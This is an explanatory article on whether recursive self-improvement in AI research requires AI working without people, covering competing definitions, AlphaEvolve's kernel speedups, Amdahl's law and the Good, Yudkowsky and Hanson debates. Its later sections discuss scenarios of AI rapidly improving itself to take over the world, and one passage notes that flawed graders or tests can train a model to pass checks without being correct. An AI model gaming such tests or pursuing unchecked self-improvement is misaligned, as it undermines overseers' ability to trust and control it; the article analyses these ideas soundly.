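# Recursive self-improvement and ordinary AI assistance in AI research: does the feedback loop need AI that works without people?

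## What do recursive self-improvement and AI assistance mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) contributes to research that produces better AI, which then contributes more. Writers on computing have discussed the idea since the 1960s, long before machines could take part in such research. At the companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, those models now write much of the code, run experiments and help interpret the results. Most of this is AI assistance, meaning that the AI carries out tasks within research that people direct. Researchers disagree about whether assistance already counts as recursive self-improvement or whether the term should apply only when AI does the research alone.

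In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the subject with participants from leading AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the workshop's report, says that the leading companies already use their own best models to help build better ones, often before releasing those models to the public. Some observers see this as the opening stage of fully automated research, which could rapidly accelerate what AI can do and leave people less able to understand and control it. Others see it as a "mundane extension of existing software tools", comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to digital spreadsheets.

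On the mundane view, AI is like better programming languages, which multiplied what programmers could produce and helped them write still better languages. Few people would call that the beginning of an intelligence explosion, the very fast, compounding rise in AI capability that some expect from automated research. Someone who holds this view can therefore accept that AI speeds up AI research and still expect people to drive the work. Toner and colleagues found that participants easily talked past one another because they pictured automation proceeding differently. Some of the confusion also comes from the vocabulary.

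### What AI research consists of

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, or cheaper to train and run. It covers collecting data, inventing algorithms and training procedures, designing better chips and building tools for models to use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also counts safety and security research as AI R&D.

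Suppose a team suspects that removing near-duplicate pages from its training text would improve a model's arithmetic. This is a hypothesis, and somebody has to decide to test it before many others. Designing the experiment means choosing what to compare, writing and debugging the code, and preparing the two datasets. Running a small experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but a large one means spreading the job over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Chan and colleagues note that the staff who monitor big training runs rely on rules of thumb and intervene as trouble arises. Then somebody analyses the results, decides whether to believe them and picks the next question. Somebody also has to set the laboratory's overall direction by deciding which lines of research to pursue and how much computing power each one gets.

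Laboratories often divide these jobs between research engineers, who mostly build and run things, and research scientists, who mostly decide what is worth building and what the results mean. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks roughly from easiest to hardest to automate, as they appear now: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, lists more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A single figure for how automated AI research has become would hide a lot of variation among these tasks. A company also has to raise money, hire people and rent or buy hardware. Toner and colleagues don't count these functions as core AI R&D, so a company could in principle automate its research and still employ people for everything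 else.

AI research needs computing power and data as well as labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how these inputs combine in two steps. First, researchers' labour and experiment compute (the computing power used to test ideas) produce better algorithms. AI now adds to the labour, and it needs computing power of its own to run. Economists can measure the product of this step as algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute it takes to reach a given capability. By one measure, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700. Second, those algorithms combine with training compute and data to produce a more capable model. The feedback loop closes when that model is used to work on the next round of algorithms.

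Public figures on what laboratories spend on each input are patchy. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and another that OpenAI devoted only a tenth of its 2024 R&D compute to final training runs and the rest to experiments. They found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The range of inputs matters for any argument about independence because an AI able to replace every researcher would replace only the labour, and would still need chips to experiment on, chips to run on, and data.

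### Competing definitions

Tom Cunningham, that paper's lead author, works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. His separate survey of the vocabulary, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), collects quotations from the statistician I. J. Good in 1965 through to June 2026. Most of the terms appear only once, but "recursive self-improvement" caught on, with several meanings. A METR note by two of the economics paper's authors sorts current usage into three groups: any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and growth that is fully autonomous.

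The press and some prominent technologists use the term "recursive self-improvement" most loosely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, saw signs of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and called this process recursive self-improvement. AI has plainly met that standard, but the standard is very low. Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost any technology in human history could be described as contributing to its own improvement.

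Faster-than-exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at shorter and shorter intervals instead of regular ones, is a much harder test. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, sets conditions of this kind. The loop must be closed, so that models keep improving themselves and producing more models. It must amplify itself: "The next models will yield even bigger improvements than the current ones." It must also keep running without losing efficiency to friction. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but still expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, which is why the essay calls the present process "lossy" self-improvement. Because the loop must be closed, the definition also involves autonomy, although METR classifies it as a definition based on growth.

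In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark define recursive self-improvement as "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that "we are not there yet". Their definition doesn't mention speed, so an AI that built its successor unaided would satisfy it even if it took twice as long as a human team.

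Clark's own newsletter that month, *Import AI 460* (Clark, 2026), defined recursive self-improvement more broadly. It kept autonomous design of a successor as the "maximalist" version and added a "prosaic" one, "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves". Clark thinks the prosaic kind has started at Anthropic, chiefly because the amount of code merged into the company's codebase rose eightfold, but calls this evidence suggestive and inconclusive. The caution seems right, since lines of code measure quantity and a compounding speed-up would have to appear over several rounds of improvement.

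*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by how much work each improvement takes, regardless of how much time it takes or whether people are involved. A system makes a "recursive gain" when it helps to produce a successor that can achieve a comparable further improvement with less work. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a whole sequence of systems. The paper distinguishes this from speed, because progress can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work, if enough extra contributors work in parallel and share what they find.

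So a laboratory whose engineers merge eight times as much code with AI's help has recursive self-improvement in Axios's sense and perhaps in Clark's prosaic sense, but not in Lambert's or Anthropic's. All four could agree on the facts about the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues responded by giving up the term for technical purposes and asking instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. They keep "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case of capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Their definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds the human workforce constant and does not require it to disappear.

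### Three separate questions

The definitions differ on whether AI feeds back into AI research, whether that feedback keeps accelerating progress, and whether the research still needs people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They warn that evidence of AI assisting research does not establish either that better AI reinforces the assistance or that research can sustain itself autonomously. They add that no individual system has to redesign itself for any of this to happen, because the gains can pass from one model to the next through an ordinary research process.

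Only five combinations of answers are possible. Feedback must exist before it can accelerate anything, and if research does not need people, AI must be doing it, which is already feedback.

| Does AI feed back into AI research? | Does the feedback sustain acceleration? | Does the research need people? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Anthropic's early years, when staff wrote code and documents themselves, as at any other technology company |
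| Yes | No | Yes | Laboratories today, on a rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, who also think the feedback is strengthening |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A future in which efficiency gains keep compounding while people set directions and judge results, one of three that Anthropic describes |
| Yes | No | No | AI runs all of the research, but new ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them |
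| Yes | Yes | No | AI systems build their own successors, and the supply of computing power sets the pace |

The top row is an approximation, since AI has long fed back into its own development in small ways. The middle row needs a more serious caveat. In Anthropic's scenario, gains compound under human direction, but Favaro and Clark do not say whether the gains would keep compounding if the company stopped adding staff and chips. The scenario illustrates a possibility, as does one of the models of automation that Toner and colleagues describe, in which very rapid progress keeps creating new work for people.

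Two of these rows bear on whether a feedback loop needs independent AI. Independence is not necessary if acceleration can sustain itself while people still direct the research, and it is not sufficient if progress slows even when AI can run all of the research. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues reply that diminishing returns or a shortage of some other input could prevent it.

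### Working alone and doing without people

"Without people" can describe a single task or an entire research programme. Task autonomy is an AI system's ability to finish a delegated piece of work without human help. Full automation means that all of AI R&D runs without needing human input. A system can have a high degree of task autonomy while the laboratory using it remains far from full automation.

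An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows that AI can do most of the work in a research project and still depend on people. The company asked a group of Claude agents (models that pursue a goal over many steps, using software tools) to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Over 800 cumulative hours, the agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with one another and designed every experiment. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Favaro and Clark call setting the direction "the only meaningful role a human played". That role took very few hours, but it belongs to the part of research that looks hardest to automate, and the agents had no problem to work on until people chose one.

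Who checks the results also matters. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts methods by how a system validates its improvements. In "human in the loop" methods, a person reviews each change. In "human on the loop" methods, an automatic signal such as a test suite scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In closed-loop methods, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the papers fall into the "on the loop" group, although the survey covers industrial practice only where companies have published it.

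Chen and colleagues also distinguish between two kinds of self-improvement. They call it bounded self-refinement when a system improves itself against a fixed, external standard, and open-ended when the system may also change the criteria and mechanism of improvement as it goes. A test that Anthropic runs on each new model is bounded. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and repeatedly rewrites, runs and times it to make it as fast as possible. Nobody has to step in during the cycle, but Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success beforehand. Chen and colleagues also recount an influential finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that their attempts can make the answers worse.

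The word "automation" has a similarly broad meaning. Toner and colleagues apply "automated AI R&D" to any use of AI that accelerates the work, and short of full automation they deliberately avoid sharply separating helping researchers from replacing them. Chan and colleagues use it for everything from using AI to suggest hypotheses to deploying teams of artificial researchers on every stage. Under either usage, a laboratory could report that it had "automated" part of its research whether or not people had stopped doing any of that work.

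The work AI could take over also differs from the work laboratories have given it. Cunningham and colleagues call R&D automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost, and they stress that "automatability does not imply automation". Slow adoption or regulation could keep people in their jobs even after AI can do the work. Among the measures that Chan and colleagues propose, capability tests and controlled comparisons of people with AI indicate whether AI could do the work, while staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time and counts of high-stakes decisions made with AI indicate whether it does. A high benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a company has changed how it works.

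AI research can need people to different degrees. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose milestones Cunningham includes in his survey, considers what would happen to a field's output if all the humans were removed. At "adequacy", the AIs could barely keep the field going on their own, "painstakingly limping along". At "parity", removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the humans would. At "supremacy", productivity would rise if the humans left. A laboratory between adequacy and supremacy could continue without its researchers but would get more done with them, so full automation might be possible for some time before any company had a reason to choose it.

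## How does AI speed up AI research when people direct the work?

When people direct the research, AI can help by saving researchers time, so that they try more ideas before training the next model, or by improving something that goes straight into that model, such as its training data or the programs that process the data. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI systems in some projects also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

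### Code and experiments

Programming is the most familiar kind of help. A researcher describes a change, and a model drafts the code, runs it and corrects the errors. The researcher still decides what the code should do and has to check that it does that. Toner and colleagues quote an Anthropic account of how its staff use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New data scientists give it the entire codebase and get back an explanation of which data feeds into what. When a system fails, security engineers give it the error records and documentation. Problems that used to take them 10 to 15 minutes of reading now take about a third of the time. One successful machine learning researcher at the CSET workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

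Choosing suitable tasks for AI takes skill. Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed some software developers down. They think AI companies have an advantage because their staff know the companies' own models well enough to give them suitable work, and because the companies tailor new models to AI research.

If AI saves a researcher ten minutes on a fault, that time helps improve the next model only if someone spends it on work towards that model. Often the laboratory also needs spare computing power for extra experiments.

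AI can also set up and monitor those experiments. In the earlier example of near-duplicate pages, an agent could write the program that removes the duplicates, start both training runs, restart either one if it crashes, and plot the results for the team to judge. Restarting runs promptly also saves computing time, because a run that crashes overnight can otherwise leave expensive chips idle until someone wakes up.

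Many faults in training code can go unnoticed because they don't stop the training. For example, code that garbles some of the training documents still produces a model, only a worse one, and nobody has an obvious reason to look for the cause. A language model can search all of the code for such mistakes at little expense. An engineer then has to confirm that a suspected fault is real, usually by training a small model with and without the correction. After that, every later run uses the corrected code. Laboratories rarely publish how many of these faults they find, so it is hard to tell how much this speeds up research.

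### Data, grading and training environments

A large language model (LLM) trains on far more text than any group of people could read, so laboratories use existing models to select training text for new ones. People write the criteria and check samples, a model scores the documents, and a program discards those with low scores. Researchers use the term "LLM-as-a-judge" when an LLM makes an assessment that would once have needed a person. Toner and colleagues found laboratories using this method at massive scale for filtering training data, grading solutions to problems and safety training.

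Models can also write the training material. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count AI curating or creating better training data as a form of recursive improvement. They think this is plausibly already happening through "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. One method is to have a current model work for a long time on a hard problem, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model on them. The next model may then reach similar answers with less computation. People still have to choose the problems and find a reliable way to check the solutions, which is much easier in mathematics than in history.

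Grading matters most in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards whatever scores well. A short program can grade an arithmetic answer but not an essay or a polite refusal to help with something dangerous, so laboratories have a grading model score thousands of such attempts against a written standard. People write the standard and audit the scores. The grades directly shape the next model, so a grader that scores confident answers above correct ones will train that model to be confident rather than correct.

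The tasks come in what researchers call environments. An environment might contain a piece of software with a broken feature, the tools needed to repair it, and tests that pass once the repair works. Building one by hand takes an engineer's time. An employee of a leading AI company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments for training future models, work that would otherwise have needed a large team. He was still deciding what to build, so this is AI assistance. The anecdote includes the number of environments but not their quality. Carelessly made environments could teach a model to pass badly written tests, so somebody has to check them.

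### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

The best public evidence about a single improvement concerns kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Training repeats the same few operations an enormous number of times, so engineers with scarce expertise spend months making kernels faster. AI suits this work because speedups are easy to measure.

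In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini models to search for better programs. It sped up a kernel used to train Gemini itself (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

Google trains Gemini on its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). A chip can't multiply two large matrices all at once, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. If the tiles are too small, the chip wastes time moving data, and if they are too large, they don't fit in its fast memory. The best size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on many details of the hardware. Engineers could either run a fresh search whenever the shapes changed, which interrupted research, or write a rule that picks a good size for any shape, which was slow and difficult. Google's engineers decided to have AlphaEvolve improve the rule.

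They first had to supply a starting program, with the parts open to change marked, and an evaluation program that scored each new version by the kernel's running time on real TPUs. They collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave half to the search and kept the other half to test whether the finished rule worked on shapes outside the search. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes similar preparation for the unrelated task of computing on encrypted data, with a programmer providing expert instructions, initial code and an evaluator.

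After that the system ran without people. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and their scores. It picks one program to improve and a few others as inspiration, and prompts Gemini with them to propose an edit. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, the evaluation program scores the result, and the new program goes into the database if it looks promising. The version in the paper used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to produce many ideas, and a more capable one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, for occasional better ones. Nobody needed to review each edit, partly because the engineers had limited edits to the code that chose the tile size. Edits couldn't change the multiplication itself, so a bad one could slow the kernel but not make its answers wrong.

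The search produced a rule that made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the experts' rule did. Engineers put it into use, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent. Novikov and colleagues report that the work took days of automated experiments instead of several months of engineering. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the same speed-ups but reports weeks of engineering rather than months, so the saving in labour is less certain than the saving in training time.

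The loop is complete only if the improvement helps produce a better AlphaEvolve. A shorter training run frees chips, which Google can use to train the next Gemini for longer or to run more experiments. The next Gemini can then replace the old one inside AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues have some evidence that this last step helps, since AlphaEvolve did worse at finding faster ways to multiply matrices when they restricted it to a single small model. They call the gains so far "moderate" and say that the feedback takes "on the order of months" to reach the next version.

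AlphaEvolve was therefore already part of a feedback loop in 2025. It had a high degree of task autonomy during the search, and people did the work before and after it. Novikov and colleagues consider its main limitation to be that it needs problems whose solutions can be evaluated automatically. A kernel can be scored by timing it, but there is no comparable way to score a laboratory's choice of what to research next.

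### From 23 per cent to 1 per cent

The kernel accounted for only a small part of the training time. Suppose that a component takes up a fraction *f* of the total and becomes *s* times as fast. The total time then falls by

*f* × (1 − 1/*s*).

If the kernel became 1.23 times as fast, the part in brackets is about 0.19, and a saving of 1 per cent implies that the kernel had taken a little over 5 per cent of the training time. If Google instead means that the kernel's running time fell by 23 per cent, its share was a little over 4 per cent. Either way, a kernel that took no time would have shortened the training by only about 5 per cent. Further work on the same kernel would also save less, because the faster kernel takes up a smaller share of the remaining training time. This rule is called Amdahl's law, and it also applies to people's work. For example, doubling the speed of a task that fills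 a tenth of a researcher's week saves a twentieth of the week.

Saving 1 per cent of a very large training run is worth a lot of money, but it contributes little to AI progress. Genewein and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency as a conservative estimate, which amounts to a 1 per cent gain about every three days. The comparison is rough, because a faster kernel speeds up calculations rather than reducing their number. Still, it suggests that a laboratory would need a steady supply of such improvements, across many components, before they noticeably changed the pace of progress.

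AlphaEvolve's other results from 2025 don't add to the 1 per cent cut in training time. It sped up a kernel for attention, the core calculation in most language models, by about 32 per cent, but the model was already serving users, so the gain made answers cheaper to produce and did not shorten training. It also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide, but these are shared across everything Google runs, so only part of the gain reaches AI research.

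### Later results and chip design

By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool inside Google. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better policies for managing a cache, a small store of frequently used data, when this had previously taken people months of concerted effort. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models while also improving the model's quality. This gain in the speed of the whole training process is far larger than the 1 per cent for Gemini. One likely reason is that Google's specialists had already spent years tuning Gemini's code, which left fewer improvements to find. Google DeepMind's update gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, and Google Cloud, which offers AlphaEvolve to businesses, still quotes the original 23 and 1 per cent.

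Google has since built a system of agents that writes whole kernels for TPUs, presented in *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Voss (2026), in *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x*, reports that MaxKernel's versions of eight kernels in production use ran on average 2.32 times as fast as those written by people. On a wider set of 50 test tasks, the average was 1.58 times. Engineers can approve steps as the system works or let it run by itself. By the formula above, a 2.32-fold speed-up of one kernel that takes 5 per cent of training time would save just under 3 per cent of that time. If eight such kernels together took 40 per cent of training time, speeding them all up by that much would save a bit less than a quarter. We therefore can't work out how much training time MaxKernel saves from the average speed-up per kernel without also knowing what share of that time its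 kernels take up.

Chip design is the slowest route. In 2025 AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices. Designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly and included the change in a forthcoming chip. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process independently found the same inefficiency, so the main benefit of AlphaEvolve's edit was that it came earlier. Google DeepMind now routinely uses AlphaEvolve to help design the next generation of TPUs, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes one of the resulting circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into the silicon. Designing a chip often takes years, and Google then has to manufacture and install it before any model can benefit, but after that every model trained on those chips gets the gain.

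### Which gains last

Genewein and colleagues point out that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more hardware, and that the two multiply. This holds only for improvements that last, not for one-off savings. If a laboratory stopped using AI tomorrow, Gemini's faster kernel would still save 1 per cent of training time, but the next software failure would again take an engineer 15 minutes.

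| Route | What the laboratory would keep | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | The finished code, but not the faster pace of work | The saving has to recur with every new task |
| Setting up and watching experiments | Whatever the experiments taught | Many experiments lead nowhere |
| Finding faults in training code | Corrected code for all later runs | Engineers can correct each fault only once |
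| Faster kernels | A cheaper operation in every run that uses it | New chips or model designs may need new kernels |
| Generating and filtering data | A dataset that later models can reuse | Better models may need harder material |
| Grading outputs | What the trained model learned from the grades | Each new round of training needs fresh grades |
| Training environments | Tasks that later models can practise on | A model that solves them every time learns little more |
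| Chip design | Better chips for as long as they run | Years pass before the first model benefits |

Time savings can still lead to lasting gains indirectly. An engineer who no longer spends the afternoon on error messages may use it to find a better training method, which can then be used in later work. But a lasting gain doesn't necessarily speed up later progress. The kernel lowered the cost of training from then on, but the next reduction had to come from a new discovery.

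For AI to get better at making those discoveries, some of the gain has to improve its abilities as well as lower its costs. Novikov and colleagues suggest one way to do this: training the next generation of Gemini on what AlphaEvolve achieves through its long searches. The new model would begin with some of the skill that the old one reached only after thousands of attempts, and would probably make the next AlphaEvolve better too. They propose this as a natural next step, and people could direct every stage of it.

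## Why have some held that the machine must improve itself without people?

AlphaEvolve's feedback loop includes people, who choose the problems, write the tests and put the results to use. The early writing on self-improving machines mostly describes a loop without them. I. J. Good thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not need human designers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later argued that people would slow the loop down, because the human brain is the one part that doesn't improve.

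### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument from there is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
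3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good therefore called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

Good's argument leaves people out because it defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses everyone at everything. Such a machine would have little use for human colleagues, so Good had no reason to ask what a team of people and machines could do. He did compare the two as they were in the 1960s, when machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation and people were more imaginative. He also thought that people would have to learn more about the brain, or about thought, before they could build the first ultraintelligent machine. Even if every step of the argument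 holds, it shows only that such a machine would be enough to start an intelligence explosion, and something less might also be enough.

Step 3 supports step 4 less well than it seems to. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a machine that designs better than people do should be able to improve on itself. Its successor would then have to improve on a design that no person could have made, and Good's premises don't show that it could, because they compare machines only with people. Even if every machine can design a better one, the gains may shrink. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent more capable than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines keep improving forever, but none is ever as much as 22 per cent more capable than the first. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*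 argues more generally that the effort needed for each further improvement will probably rise with capability, so the loop may converge.

If ideas get harder to find, Good's conclusion needs another premise about how fast they do so. Cunningham quotes one candidate, the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" (2010), which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) likewise took the key issue to be the return on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligence a system gains by applying the intelligence it has to improvement. Neither premise mentions people, so human involvement would matter only if it lowered the return. Yudkowsky had already argued that it does.

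### The unchanged brain

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) accepted that people improve themselves up to a point. They learn and practise, and one discovery helps with the next. But he argued that all these discoveries come from the brain, which is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago.

In blog posts that year he described this as a chain of causes. Natural selection produced the brain, people used it to invent science, science led to an understanding of gravity, and engineers used that understanding to build bridges. Each step adds to what people can do, but building better bridges does not improve the brain.

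An AI could improve the algorithms it runs on. For example, writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories is an ordinary programming task. If the AI that writes it uses the old algorithm itself, it can install the new one and will then be better at whatever it does next, including the next improvement. Yudkowsky was writing about such a machine by 2001 under the name "seed AI". Cunningham quotes a later definition, an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

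Yudkowsky compared the difference to spending interest and reinvesting it. A bond that pays $10 a year has paid its owner $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner uses each payment to buy more bonds, the payments themselves grow. In symbols, let *I* be the intelligence of the system under improvement. If researchers who never change add a constant amount *c* each year, then

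d*I*/d*t* = *c*,

and *I* rises in a straight line. If the system improves itself at a rate proportional to its own intelligence, then

d*I*/d*t* = *rI*,

and *I* grows exponentially. Yudkowsky didn't think that equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI. He used them to explain why trends from an age of fixed brains might not continue.

Yudkowsky also didn't think that taking people out would be enough. A compiler translates programmers' code into machine instructions, and some compilers also make the code run faster. Such a compiler might make itself 50 per cent faster by running on its own code, but only once, because running faster doesn't make it better at finding improvements. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, could rewrite some of its own rules of thumb, including the rules for finding better rules. It made some progress and then stalled.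 Yudkowsky borrowed the letter *k* from nuclear physics for the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. The process grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* cautions that self-improvement is more complicated than fission.

Yudkowsky expected a machine that improved itself to either stall or take off. He thought progress at a pace people would find ordinary was very unlikely, because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He also doubted that returns would diminish sharply at first, since natural selection had turned early ape brains into human ones without any visible slowdown. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size. This is some evidence against a barrier just below human intelligence, but little evidence about the levels above it,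 where a machine redesigning itself would be working.

### Engelbart's tools for making tools

In November 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about a real attempt to build a feedback loop that included people. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for sudden runaway improvement.

In a 1962 paper, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including building better computer tools. He and his team spent years on the plan. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, along with video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked text that later became the basis of the web.

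Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which would improve its tools by using each to improve the others. It would keep the results to itself until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He thought Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone else he knew of, although Engelbart never claimed that his team could take over the world. The team understood long before almost anyone else which tools would matter and how they could help improve one another. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, its tools hadn't made it radically productive "even at the task of improving their tools".

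Hanson concluded that an effective tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of people who make and use such tools. He doubted that Engelbart's team would have done much better if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer. He asked why anyone who found the UberTool plan unreasonable should believe that a small team of AIs, or a single one, could improve itself fast enough to take over the world.

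Yudkowsky replied in a post called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He thought Engelbart had overestimated how much of intellectual work a computer could help with. Cutting and pasting is far easier on a screen than on a typewriter, but most of the work of writing is finding good sentences and good arguments, which happens in the brain. If Engelbart overestimated the typewriter's share of the work tenfold, an expected gain of 20 per cent would be only 2 per cent. Improving the tools depended on the same mental work. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a 50 per cent rise in productivity leads to a further rise of 10 per cent, then 1 per cent, and then the gains fade away.

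Yudkowsky added that a small team gets most of its technology from elsewhere. If it makes only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds up the whole by half a per cent. Hanson had made a similar point about the large community, but the two disagreed about whether a machine could avoid this limit. Yudkowsky thought it would be "a different story" if UberTool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the work done outside.

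Engelbart's case can't settle the argument, because both explanations predict that he would fail. His team was small, as Hanson stressed, and its tools left the thinking to people, as Yudkowsky stressed. The team also ran out of money. A better test would be a small team whose tools could do a large part of the thinking, but nobody could have run that test in the 1960s.

### Prevented or only limited?

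In a comment on another of the posts, *Recursion, Magic*, Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern computers was only 10 per cent more productive than one with the tools of the 1950s, even at making better computer tools. Chip design suggests he was right to doubt it. Nobody could lay out a processor with billions of transistors by hand, so engineers have needed each generation of computers to design the next. Yudkowsky answered that a rise in productivity matters here only if it leads to tools that raise productivity again, and in computing it often has.

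Yudkowsky himself conceded that progress can compound while human brains stay the same. In his account of history, existing knowledge helped produce more knowledge, with *k* above 1, and progress was exponential or slightly faster. He expected much faster compounding from a machine that could rewrite its own intelligence.

By Amdahl's law, human work can still limit how fast research goes. If people have to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, research can become at most ten times as fast, and if they do a hundredth, at most a hundred times. Progress can keep speeding up as long as people's share of the work keeps shrinking, but the limit disappears only when that share reaches zero. This is a reason to expect faster progress from full automation, though the feedback loop can speed up a lot before then.

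Yudkowsky's choice between human tools and a self-rewriting machine also leaves out the way AI companies now use language models to do some of the thinking in research. Every few months, laboratories improve these models with help from the previous version. People direct the improvements and their own intelligence stays fixed, but the artificial part of the intelligence doing the research gets better. Engelbart's tools, such as the mouse, did none of the thinking, so improving them did not have this effect.

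### Hanson and Christiano on gradual change

In a 2008 article that Cunningham quotes, Hanson suggested that the world economy, which doubles about every 15 years, might one day double in a week to a month. But he objected to the idea that this would happen inside one machine or one small team. He argued that tools help to improve other tools throughout the economy, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three bursts in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He also noted that farming and industry had given the winners a smaller lead than earlier breakthroughs had, mainly because information leaked to competitors.

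Today's AI laboratories partly fit this picture, since they depend on chips, software and published research from thousands of other organisations. But a laboratory can keep its best model to itself for months while using it to build the next, which is closer to the UberTool plan than anything Engelbart had. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be computer copies of human brains. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out, machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, which makes Hanson's overall position less relevant than in 2008. The point about dispersed improvement doesn't depend on that forecast.

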